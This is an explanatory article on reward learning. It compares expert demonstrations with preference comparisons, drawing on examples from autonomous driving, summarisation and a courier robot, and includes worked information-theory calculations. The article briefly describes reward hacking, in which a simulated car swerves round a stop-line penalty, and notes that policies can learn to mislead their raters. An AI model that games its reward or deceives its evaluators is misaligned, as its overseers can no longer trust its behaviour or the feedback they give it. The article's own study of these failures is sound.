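# Choosing between preference feedback and expert demonstrations to specify a reward

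## What it means to learn a reward from people

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer a system's training objective from people's behaviour or judgements, instead of relying on an engineer to write it by hand. People mainly provide either demonstrations, by performing the task themselves, or preferences, by picking the better of two attempts. Researchers use both in robotics, autonomous driving and language model training.

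### A driving score that ranks a crash above staying parked

A self-driving car should reach its destination without delay, hit nothing, obey the law, keep its passengers comfortable and leave room for cyclists. Nobody has a formula that trades these goals off correctly, but engineers who want to train a car by scoring its driving have to write a formula anyway. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2017), which introduced a driving simulator of that name, used a weighted sum of five terms: distance travelled towards the goal, speed, collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane.

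*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) works out what that sum gives on a 1 km route. The car earns 1 point per metre and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 points for ending up wholly in the opposite lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A successful drive earns 1,003 points, 1,000 for distance and 3 for speed. A drive that goes well for 500 metres and then ends in a wreck in the opposite lane earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A car that never leaves its parking space earns 0, so the reward ranks crashing above staying parked. The penalty for the collision damage is equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues found the same ordering in 7 of the 9 published driving rewards they could check this way, though one of the seven came from a racing game.

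The obvious fix is a larger crash penalty, but its size is hard to choose. With a penalty of 10,000 points, a trip that ends in a crash scores about −9,499, well below staying parked. But driving still scores higher on average than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in ten. Lowering that limit to one crash in a million such trips takes a penalty of around a billion points. Every penalty implies a tolerable crash rate, whether or not the designer has calculated it. Knox and colleagues estimated that none of the nine rewards implied a rate lower than that of a legally drunk American teenager. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

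Adding terms can create new problems. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with eight hand-written terms, one of which penalises crossing a stop line on red. On their map, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the line. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score but that people do not want. The researchers can fix this case by adding another penalty. They can't do the same for failing to yield, because they have not yet found a general algorithm that decides whether a car yielded at a stop line, although a person watching a clip of the junction can usually tell.

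A reward with very few terms leaves too much of the desired behavior unspecified. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave cars +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The cars learned to reach the goal, but some drove through narrow gaps where a more human-like policy waited.

### Policy, trajectory, reward

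A *policy* is the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action in the current situation. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at the task, as a sequence of situations and actions, and a *segment* is a short stretch of one. A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour. Usually it gives a number to each step, and the total for a trajectory τ is the sum over its steps:

r(τ) = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(last step)

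Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the average of this total. The policy makes attempts, the reward function scores them, and the learning procedure makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The procedure doesn't check whether the score reflects what the designer intended, so a better optimiser only finds loopholes in the reward function sooner.

For some tasks, a program called a *verifier* can check the result, for example by running tests on software, and its output can serve as the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, counts only a limited subset of language-model tasks as verifiable. The rest need human evaluation, which requires collecting data from people.

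A *demonstration* might be a recording of a driver who approaches a junction, slows, lets a van pass and pulls out. A *preference*, or comparison, might come from someone who watches two simulated clips of that junction. In one clip the car waits for the van, and in the other it pulls out and the van has to brake. The viewer picks the first without giving a score or a reason, and need not know how to drive.

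### Copying, inferring and comparing

Three methods turn such data into a trained policy, and people often confuse them.

Imitation trains the policy to do what the demonstrator did in the same situation. Roboticists also call it behavioural cloning, and language-model developers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses no reward function. Training makes the recorded actions more probable, one action at a time. When the policy drifts into a situation that no recording covers, it has nothing to copy, and small errors compound. More recordings help, but it can take a lot of them. When Cornelisse and colleagues ran an imitation-based driving model among replays of human traffic, it caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes after training on 30 minutes of recordings, and in 1.6% after training on 52 days' worth.

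Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the same recordings and searches for a reward function under which they are near-optimal. A typical algorithm repeatedly trains a policy on a candidate reward, compares the policy's driving with the recordings, and adjusts the reward. This is more work than copying, but it gives the engineer a rule that can score trajectories no demonstrator drove, including on roads none of them visited. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes the originators of IRL, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

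In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of the policy's own attempts, and a *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on those scores, and the improved policy produces new attempts for people to compare. According to *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), the practical difference from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that the algorithm, rather than the expert, supplies the trajectories. People can therefore judge the mistakes the policy actually makes.

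Usage is looser than these definitions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a three-step recipe for language models that starts with training a model to follow a user's questions, often by SFT. A language model "trained with RLHF" has therefore usually learned from demonstrations as well. Some newer methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

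### A model of noisy choice

People make mistakes, both when they drive and when they judge driving, and a learner needs some assumption about how. IRL and RLHF can share one. Suppose a person faces a set of options, each with a reward r. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), so that

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r) over all the options]

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, regardless of reward. As β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. At intermediate values, the person often confuses options with similar rewards but seldom picks one that is much worse than the best. Psychologists and economists use the same formula to model human choice, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses it to model many kinds of human feedback in a single framework.

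A comparison is the case with two options, A and B:

P(A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))]

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls the backbone of reward modelling. If waiting for the van in the junction clips has a reward 2 higher than pushing in, a viewer with β = 1 prefers waiting with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A less reliable viewer, with β = 0.5, prefers it 73% of the time. If the two clips have equal reward, the formula gives 50% whatever β is.

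Learning reverses this calculation by inferring rewards from choices. If 88 viewers out of 100 prefer the car that waits, the reward difference that best explains the count, at β = 1, is about 2. Training a reward model does this for thousands of pairs at once, adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only reward differences, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. Comparisons alone also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, since a difference of 2 at β = 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 1 at β = 2. Practitioners commonly fix β at 1 and let the scale of the rewards adjust to fit the choices.

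A demonstration fits the same model with a much longer list of options. The driver who let the van pass could have done anything else the car allows, so the learner treats the recording as a choice among all possible trajectories:

P(demonstration) = exp(β × r(demonstration)) / [sum of exp(β × r) over all possible trajectories]

An option with a given advantage is much less likely to be chosen from a longer list. With an advantage of 2 over a single alternative, its probability of being chosen is 88%. With the same advantage over each of a thousand alternatives, the probability falls to 0.7%, and the advantage has to be about 8.9 to bring it back to 88%. A learner that assumes the driver is competent will therefore infer that the recorded drive is better than most of what the driver could have done.

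That sum can have too many terms for any computer to add up. The cars in Sisask and colleagues' work choose among 13 steering angles and 7 accelerations ten times a second, which makes 91 options per step and roughly 10³⁹² possible action sequences in 20 seconds. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, name this as a main reason why the model is hard to apply to demonstrations. Practical IRL algorithms rely on sampling or simplifying assumptions. Comparisons avoid the problem because the denominator has only two terms.

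A comparison gives the learner the exact options the person saw, but in a demonstration the learner has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can spoil the inferred reward. Suppose the driver waited because the gearbox was slow to engage. A learner that counts an instant start among the options will attribute the delay to caution. The noisy-choice formula is also an assumption about people, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats a correct model of the human as instrumental in identifying the reward.

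### Origins

Methods for learning rewards from demonstrations and from preferences developed largely separately. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to characterise every reward function under which a given policy is optimal, and found the set awkwardly large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since under that reward all behaviour is equally good. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations, and cited driving as a case where the trade-offs are hard to write down. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. Work on preferences increased around 2010. Akrour and colleagues fitted scores to an expert's rankings of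 trajectories, and Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provided a formal framework. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained neural-network reward models on comparisons of short segments, a method that developers of language models later adopted. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace a longer history and stress that costs, rewards and preferences, all of which feed into RLHF, are different kinds of thing.

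### What a chooser has to settle

The choice between demonstrations and preferences depends first on whether the available people can do the task or can only recognise when someone has done it well. It also depends on how much one demonstration or comparison narrows down the reward, and how much each costs to collect. Anyone considering demonstrations needs to know how an algorithm infers a reward from them, where it tends to go wrong, and whether expert answers can serve the same purpose for a language model. Preferences need the same scrutiny, since a reward model can fit people's comparisons and still train the policy toward the wrong behaviour. Many projects can collect some of each, and must decide whether to begin with demonstrations and refine with preferences or to fit a single reward model to both. Whatever the source, somebody should test the learned reward before training a policy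 on it at length, and should ask how far published comparisons between the two kinds of data apply to the task.

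## Finding out whether people can do the task or only judge it

Before collecting any data, a reward designer can check whether the available people can do the task well and whether they can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The answers often rule out either demonstrations or preference feedback, and occasionally both.

### Four combinations of doing and judging

Most adults can summarise a short online post, and most can say which of two summaries is better. Demonstrations and preferences are therefore both options for tasks like this.

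Controlling a robot arm is harder than judging how well it moves. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes poor demonstrations on robots to the difficulty of remote control, the number of joints to coordinate and people's cognitive limits. Someone who jerks the arm across a table with a joystick can still watch two recordings and choose the smoother one, and Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using only comparisons. Imitation is a bad choice for such tasks because the policy would copy the jerks, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is risky because it assumes near-optimal demonstrations.

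Some people can do a task but can't reliably judge other people's attempts at it. A programmer may write a working function but miss the bug in a colleague's version, because checking unfamiliar code means reconstructing someone else's reasoning. If such people compared code without help, their comparisons would train a reward model to favour code that looks right. The project needs either demonstrations from them or a way for them to check the code, such as tests they can run.

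Research on the risks of future AI systems comes close to the worst case, in which people can neither do the task reliably nor judge it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that such work often depends on forecasts, so there is nothing to check an answer against. Experts can write a research proposal, but they can't be sure that it is good, and they often disagree when they compare proposals. Neither their demonstrations nor their preferences are reliable enough to use unchanged. The developer can narrow the task to parts that people can check, wait for outcomes, or help the judges with tools and discussion.

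### The argument that judging is easier

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that for many problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but has no quick way to find one. Supporters of preference learning make a similar argument about people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) expected reward modelling to scale better than demonstrations to tasks that take a lot of skill or time to demonstrate well.

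The analogy to sudoku is loose, because a sudoku has written rules that a completed grid either satisfies or doesn't. People who give preferences usually compare two imperfect attempts with no such rules, so judging is easier only if they can recognize quality without them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, looked for the same asymmetry in neural networks, where they call it a generation-verification gap. They wanted to explain why RLHF, which trains a reward model first, usually gives better results than training on the preferences directly. This is puzzling because the reward model adds no human data, and processing data can only lose information.

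In an idealised setting, Swamy and colleagues proved, both routes end at the same policy. Any policy π defines a reward for a whole answer, namely the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words):

r_π(answer) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(last token)

Leaving aside some details, direct training fits this reward to the preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a separate reward model can represent exactly these rewards and no others. Fitted to the same preferences, it ends up as the same r_π. The reinforcement learning step, in a version that also rewards variety, then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r_π(answer)). Since r_π is a sum of log-probabilities, exp(r_π(answer)) is the probability that π already gave the answer, so training a separate reward model first produces the same π as direct training.

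In the researchers' experiments, training a reward model first still helped. They trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts, either directly on preferences or through a reward model, using the same starting model, preferences and optimiser. On the reward-model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this beat direct training by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate, whatever share of the preference data they used. More training doesn't seem to explain the gain, because nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the result.

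Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A network can therefore learn a fairly simple scoring rule accurately from limited preferences. Training on that rule limits the search to policies that do well by some simple rule, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

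They also tried to remove the gap between writing and judging. When they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, the detour gained at most about 1 point. They then scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a metric that essentially counts how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A network can score by that metric only if it has learned the references, in which case it can also write them out. The detour gained nothing on this task.

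This is good evidence that the gap matters, but it comes from small models on one kind of task. It also concerns how complicated a function a network has to learn, not how hard people find judging. Since both routes start from preferences, the result favours learning a reward over training on the preferences directly, but it doesn't favour preferences over demonstrations. As Swamy and colleagues note, Ng and Russell made the same kind of argument for IRL, that a reward can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. A project with only demonstrations may therefore also gain by inferring a reward from them.

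### When quality comes in degrees

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared preferences with demonstrations on a large scale. They trained one set of models to imitate demonstrations, which were about 123,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then paid people to compare pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to the 64,832 comparisons and used it to train policies. Judges preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times as large, the figure was 43%.

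The preference-trained models therefore wrote better summaries than the people whose summaries they started from. Part of their lead came from writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their win rate by about 5 points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time. A bigger problem is that unpaid posters wrote the demonstrations casually, whereas trained and supervised workers made the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so nobody knows how well an imitation model would have done with the same investment in expert writing.

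A year later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on nine tasks, using models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each task had pairs of a better and a worse item. One model was trained to imitate the better item, and another was trained to score it above the worse one. They then measured how accurately each model picked out good items. The imitation model's choice was the item to which it assigned a higher probability.

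Scoring did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees: summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and judging which of two situations was more pleasant. Its lead often grew with model size. The two did about equally well on pass-or-fail tasks, such as whether Python code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. Imitation loses little on these because all correct answers are equally good and it can train on every one. When quality varies more finely, it must either discard all but the best examples or copy many mediocre ones.

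There are reasons to be cautious about the pass-or-fail result. The code models had already seen a great deal of Python, which made imitation hard to beat, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that similar experiments on mathematics problems came out differently. They also measured how well models recognise good work, without training policies on the scores. Still, the result suggests a reasonable default. Comparisons are worth collecting when quality comes in degrees, but for right-or-wrong answers, a set of correct demonstrations or a verifier may do as well.

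### When judging is as hard as doing

Judges can stop noticing improvements while models are still getting better. Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with pairs of models and choose the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Both models were far weaker than those of 2026.

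Expertise and time don't always solve the problem. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed the proposals and revised their scores.

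People who have just talked something over tend to agree, whether or not they are right, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had discussed the same proposals separately. By that measure, discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only where a researcher reported strong confidence, which was the case for fewer than a fifth of the judgements, and there agreement rose from 59% to 68%. To build their final set of 92 pairs, they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which brought estimated agreement to 77%. Experts can therefore judge research proposals to some extent, provided that most of their judgements are discarded.

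Recordings of the discussions suggest why. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would work, which only results can settle. In another 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and tractability, so there may be no right answer for a reward model to learn.

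Judging work before anyone has done it is especially hard. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise a sound method in advance. It uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the reviewers' scores as labels. The reviewers had more to go on than someone judging only a proposal, because they could read the submission itself. A project that can wait for results should therefore have people compare the results rather than the proposals.

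An AI system that does the task well may still not judge it well enough to stand in for the judges. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models design a series of experiments on eight research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. On TASTE, the best model matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of pairs of proposals. AI systems in this field therefore seem to be further ahead at doing the work than at judging it, although the two tests covered different models and different skills, and experiments produce a score to learn from, which proposals don't.

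### What each kind of data costs

Comparisons save time over demonstrations when attempts are slow to produce but quick to inspect. A demonstration takes at least as long as the task, while a comparison requires inspecting two attempts. Comparing two 20-second driving clips can therefore take longer than driving for 20 seconds.

Stiennon and colleagues did not have to pay anyone to write summaries, because Reddit posters had already written them. The team reports that the comparisons took thousands of labeller hours. Even two thousand hours would average almost two minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons. Labellers spent part of that time writing down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post. They were freelancers without special qualifications, but they went through paid training, and the researchers gave them regular feedback, held office hours and dismissed the weakest.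 Training the largest policy also took about 320 GPU-days, computation that plain imitation avoids.

Expert judgement takes more time. The TASTE researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing every 15 proposals, or 10 minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* made the same calculation and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. In total, the judging took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair that survived the filters. Doing research takes even longer. A single attempt at one of Sherburn's problems can take 120 hours, though the person may spend much of that time waiting for a computer.

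### A small pilot

If single attempts are short, a pilot can settle most of this for a particular task in a few days. The following version borrows from both projects and needs six experts and 30 cases.

1. Choose cases across the real range of the task, including hard ones. Each expert does ten alone, so that every case has attempts by two people. Record the time each attempt takes.
2. Show each pair of attempts, without names and in random order, to the four experts who did neither. Each judge picks the better one, states a confidence level and says whether either attempt is good enough to copy. Record the time again.
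3. Mix in some pairs with a known answer, made by taking an attempt and adding or repairing one flaw.
4. Count how often two judges of the same pair agree, separately for each confidence level.
5. Have the judges discuss their choices in twos and revise them. Then compare only judges who did not talk to each other.

If a system can already attempt the task, some pairs should come from it, because people will have to judge its attempts later.

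Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but one can be estimated from the other. Suppose each judge is right with probability a, whichever attempt is better, and that their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². If they agree 75% of the time, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

so a = (1 + √0.5) / 2, or about 0.85. Each judge is right about 85% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 0.15, for judges who are nearly always wrong.) By the same formula, 60% agreement implies 72% accuracy, and 90% implies 95%.

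Stiennon and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on the assumption of independence. Their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was right 83% of the time if their errors were independent. The majority of three such labellers should then be right about 92% of the time and agree with a researcher of similar accuracy in about 78% of cases. The majority actually agreed with the researcher in 77% of cases, up from 72% for a single labeller, so the assumption was roughly correct for this task. The one-point shortfall may be chance, or the labellers may have shared a few mistakes.

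Shared mistakes raise agreement while lowering accuracy. If both judges fall for the same superficial feature in 20% of pairs and err independently in the rest, 75% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of only about 64%. Length may be one such feature. When Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, other people preferred the improved version 84% of the time, but only 76% when the edit had made it shorter. Policies can also learn to mislead their raters. The pairs with a known answer partly guard against these problems because they measure accuracy directly.

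Known pairs also help explain low agreement, which may only mean that two competent experts produced equally good work. If the judges do well on the known pairs but disagree on the others, they can judge, and the other attempts were too close to separate. If they fail on the known pairs too, the project should not rely on their comparisons. Low confidence alone is no reason to discard a judgement. Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels made their reward model more accurate, although low-confidence judgements in TASTE agreed no better than chance.

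Thirty cases are enough to reveal a large problem but too few to detect small differences. If two judges agree on 75% of 30 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 87%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69% to 93%. Using all four judges narrows the range somewhat. A team needs several hundred pairs if its decision depends on whether agreement is 70% or 80%.

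## Working out how much a demonstration or a comparison tells the learner

If people can both do a task and judge it, the designer can compare how quickly demonstrations and preferences narrow down the reward. Information theory uses *bits* to measure how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if the learner had assigned both answers equal probability, and less otherwise. An answer chosen from a longer list can provide more.

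### A courier robot with five routes

Suppose a courier robot has five ways across town, and the quicker ones take it close to pedestrians more often.

| Route | Minutes | Close passes | Best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| B | 11 | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| C | 13 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 16 | 1 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 4 to 5 |

The unknown is λ, the number of minutes that the robot's operator would give up to avoid one close pass. The reward for a route is −(minutes + λ × close passes), and the learner initially treats every λ from 0 to 5 as equally likely. Route B takes one minute longer than A and avoids one close pass, so it is better than A if λ is above 1. The same calculation for the other neighbouring pairs gives the last column.

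Each of the five routes is best over a fifth of λ's range. If the operator demonstrates the best route without error, the learner sees one of five equally likely answers and gains log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. For example, if she demonstrates route C, the learner can infer that λ lies between 2 and 3.

A comparison splits the range at one point, which is the slower route's extra minutes divided by the number of passes it avoids. For A and E this is 10 / 4 = 2.5, the middle of the range, so the answer gives the learner 1 bit, the most any comparison can give. A and B split the range at 1. The learner already expects an 80% chance that she will choose B, so her answer gives it only 0.72 bits on average.

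One demonstration therefore tells the learner more than one comparison. A second demonstration adds nothing, because she would show C again, but asking her to compare A with E still helps. Although she prefers C to both, her choice between them shows whether λ is below or above 2.5, which halves the remaining range.

Three well-chosen comparisons tell the learner more than the demonstration did. If she prefers A to E, the learner asks her to compare A and C, which splits the range at 1.5, and then asks about one more pair. After three answers, the learner has narrowed λ to a range 0.5 or 1 wide and gained 2.92 bits on average. More comparisons of these five routes would add nothing. Demonstrations provide at most 2.32 bits, however many she gives.

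More bits don't always lead to better behaviour. Route C is best for any λ between 2 and 3, so the extra bit doesn't change the robot's choice in this town. The robot would need that bit in a town where a five-minute detour avoids two close passes, because that detour is worth taking only if λ is above 2.5.

### Mistakes and minutes

Mistakes reduce the value of both kinds of answer. The expected information from an answer is

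information = H(answer) − H(answer, if the learner knew the reward)

where H is entropy, the average of log₂(1 / probability) over the possible answers. The first term is how unsure the learner is about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew exactly what she wanted, because she sometimes gets it wrong.

Suppose the operator shows the right route 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. The first term is still 2.32 bits. The second is 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 4 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 1.77 bits, so the demonstration gives 0.55 bits. If she answers the comparison of A and E correctly 90% of the time, it gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. These errors reduce the information from the demonstration by three quarters and from the comparison by about half, so the two are now nearly equal.

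We then divide the bits by the minutes of her time. Walking the robot along the best route takes 14 minutes on average, so an error-free demonstration gives 0.17 bits a minute. Reading the figures for two routes on a screen might take half a minute, so an error-free comparison would give 2 bits a minute. If she has to watch recordings of A and E at normal speed instead, she spends 30 minutes on the same bit.

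The demonstration can also be made quicker. If she can draw the route on a map in one minute, an error-free demonstration gives 2.32 bits a minute, slightly more than the half-minute comparison. But with the error rates above, the drawn route gives 0.55 bits a minute and the comparison gives 1.06.

Comparisons are generally the better use of time if the ratio of demonstration time to comparison time is greater than the ratio of bits from a demonstration to bits from a comparison. The ratio of bits is 2.3 for the error-free operator and almost exactly 1 for the one who makes mistakes. These values apply only to the first question, because each answer changes what the learner still needs to know.

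### Small budgets and unlimited data

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of what happened with the courier. They assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features such as minutes and close passes, and that people never make mistakes. Every judgement then gives the learner an inequality:

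w · [Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)] ≥ 0

Here Φ is the list of a trajectory's feature totals and w is the list of unknown weights. A demonstration gives many inequalities, because the demonstrated trajectory must be at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. A comparison gives only one, but it can involve any two trajectories.

Their proposition is that the set of weights consistent with every possible comparison is strictly smaller than the set consistent with every possible demonstration. Every inequality that comes from a demonstration could also come from a comparison, so unlimited comparisons rule out at least as many weights. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best one, like A and E, while demonstrations can leave their order open. The result holds only if there is at least one pair whose order the demonstrations don't already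 imply.

An experiment by Larian and colleagues confirms that demonstrations do better with a small budget. They used one small gridworld, a map of squares where the reward depends on the type of square. They drew between 1 and 20 random questions of each kind, measured the share of possible weights that remained, and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget. Comparisons came close from about 15 questions but did not overtake them, so only the proof supports the advantage of comparisons.

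Drawing the pairs at random also puts comparisons at a disadvantage. In a second set of maps, which contained lava, the reward depended mostly on avoiding the lava, but two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it. The learner therefore gained little from many of the comparisons.

Even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to determine the reward. Suppose the courier's operator also cares about stairs, but none of the five routes has any. The stairs entry is then zero in every difference Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected), so the learner can give stairs any weight without contradicting any answer. In a town with stairs, a wrong weight could send the robot down the wrong route. The same problem arises if two features always rise and fall together, since the learner can't tell which one the operator cares about. Larian and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises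 whenever a second environment contains differences between trajectories that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce.

They therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks a varied set of environments and then picks questions within them. To test it, they measured *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. On maps not used for teaching, regret was zero or close to it, and it was noticeably higher when the same number of questions was drawn at random. A designer can't simply run the algorithm, because it needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, but can collect feedback in several different environments.

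### What unlimited data cannot determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They ask which rewards a learner could never tell apart, even with infinite data from people who behave exactly as the learner assumes.

Demonstrations from an error-free expert show only which actions are best in the situations the expert reaches. Almost any reward fits in other situations, provided it gives the expert no reason to go there. An expert who makes mistakes according to the noisy-choice formula reveals more, because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Two kinds of change to the reward still don't affect the demonstrations.

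Demonstrations don't reveal a bonus that the robot later loses. Suppose the robot gains 5 points on entering the market square and loses 5 on leaving. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonus doesn't change the total for any complete route through the square, so a demonstrator has no reason to behave differently. Comparing complete routes doesn't reveal the bonus either, but comparing short segments does, because a segment can end inside the square, before the robot loses the points.

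The other kind of change involves chance. Suppose the robot slips on half of its trips down an icy ramp. A reward of −10 for slipping and 0 for staying upright averages the same as a reward of −5 whether or not it slips, so a demonstrator would use the ramp equally often under either. Someone comparing recordings can tell the two rewards apart, because she sees whether the robot slipped. If better tyres stop the robot slipping, the ramp's average reward rises to 0 under the first reward but stays at −5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment responds differently to the robot's actions, a reward learned from demonstrations in the old one can be wrong by any amount, so those demonstrations can't guarantee good behaviour in the new environment.

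With unlimited data, a learner can learn more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If λ is 2, route A counts as 18 minutes in total for the courier's operator and E counts as 20. An error-free operator always picks A, which shows only that λ is below 2.5. An operator with a β of 1 picks A 88% of the time, and a learner that knows β can infer from the 88% that the routes differ by 2 minutes, and therefore that λ is exactly 2.

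That advantage depends on the formula describing her mistakes correctly. A learner that assumed β = 0.5 would infer a difference of 4 minutes and conclude that λ is 1.5. The advantage also depends on getting many independent answers to the same question, but a real operator would probably remember her earlier answers.

If a robot stays in the environment where it learned, most of these ambiguities are harmless, because the rewards that still fit the data all lead to the same best policies. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the options. Suppose the operator prefers a 10-minute trip to a 12-minute one, and a 12-minute trip to a 20-minute one. The learner still can't tell whether she would prefer a guaranteed 12-minute trip or a route over a bridge that is open half the time, which takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 20 if it is closed.

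A second kind of data reduces the ambiguity only if it can distinguish rewards that the first cannot. Skalse and colleagues found that, within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar things undetermined. Like Larian and colleagues, they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### The more informative type depends on β

A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chooses among many options instead of two, but this depends on how reliably she chooses. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in simulated gridworlds. Even when the person was equally reliable at both, the best demonstration was more informative than the best comparison only at high reliability (high β), and it was less informative at low β.

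The courier shows the same crossover if the operator chooses among all five routes, or between A and E, according to the noisy-choice formula:

| β | Chance of preferring a route that is one minute better | Demonstration | A against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.03 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.68 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.94 bits | 0.98 bits |

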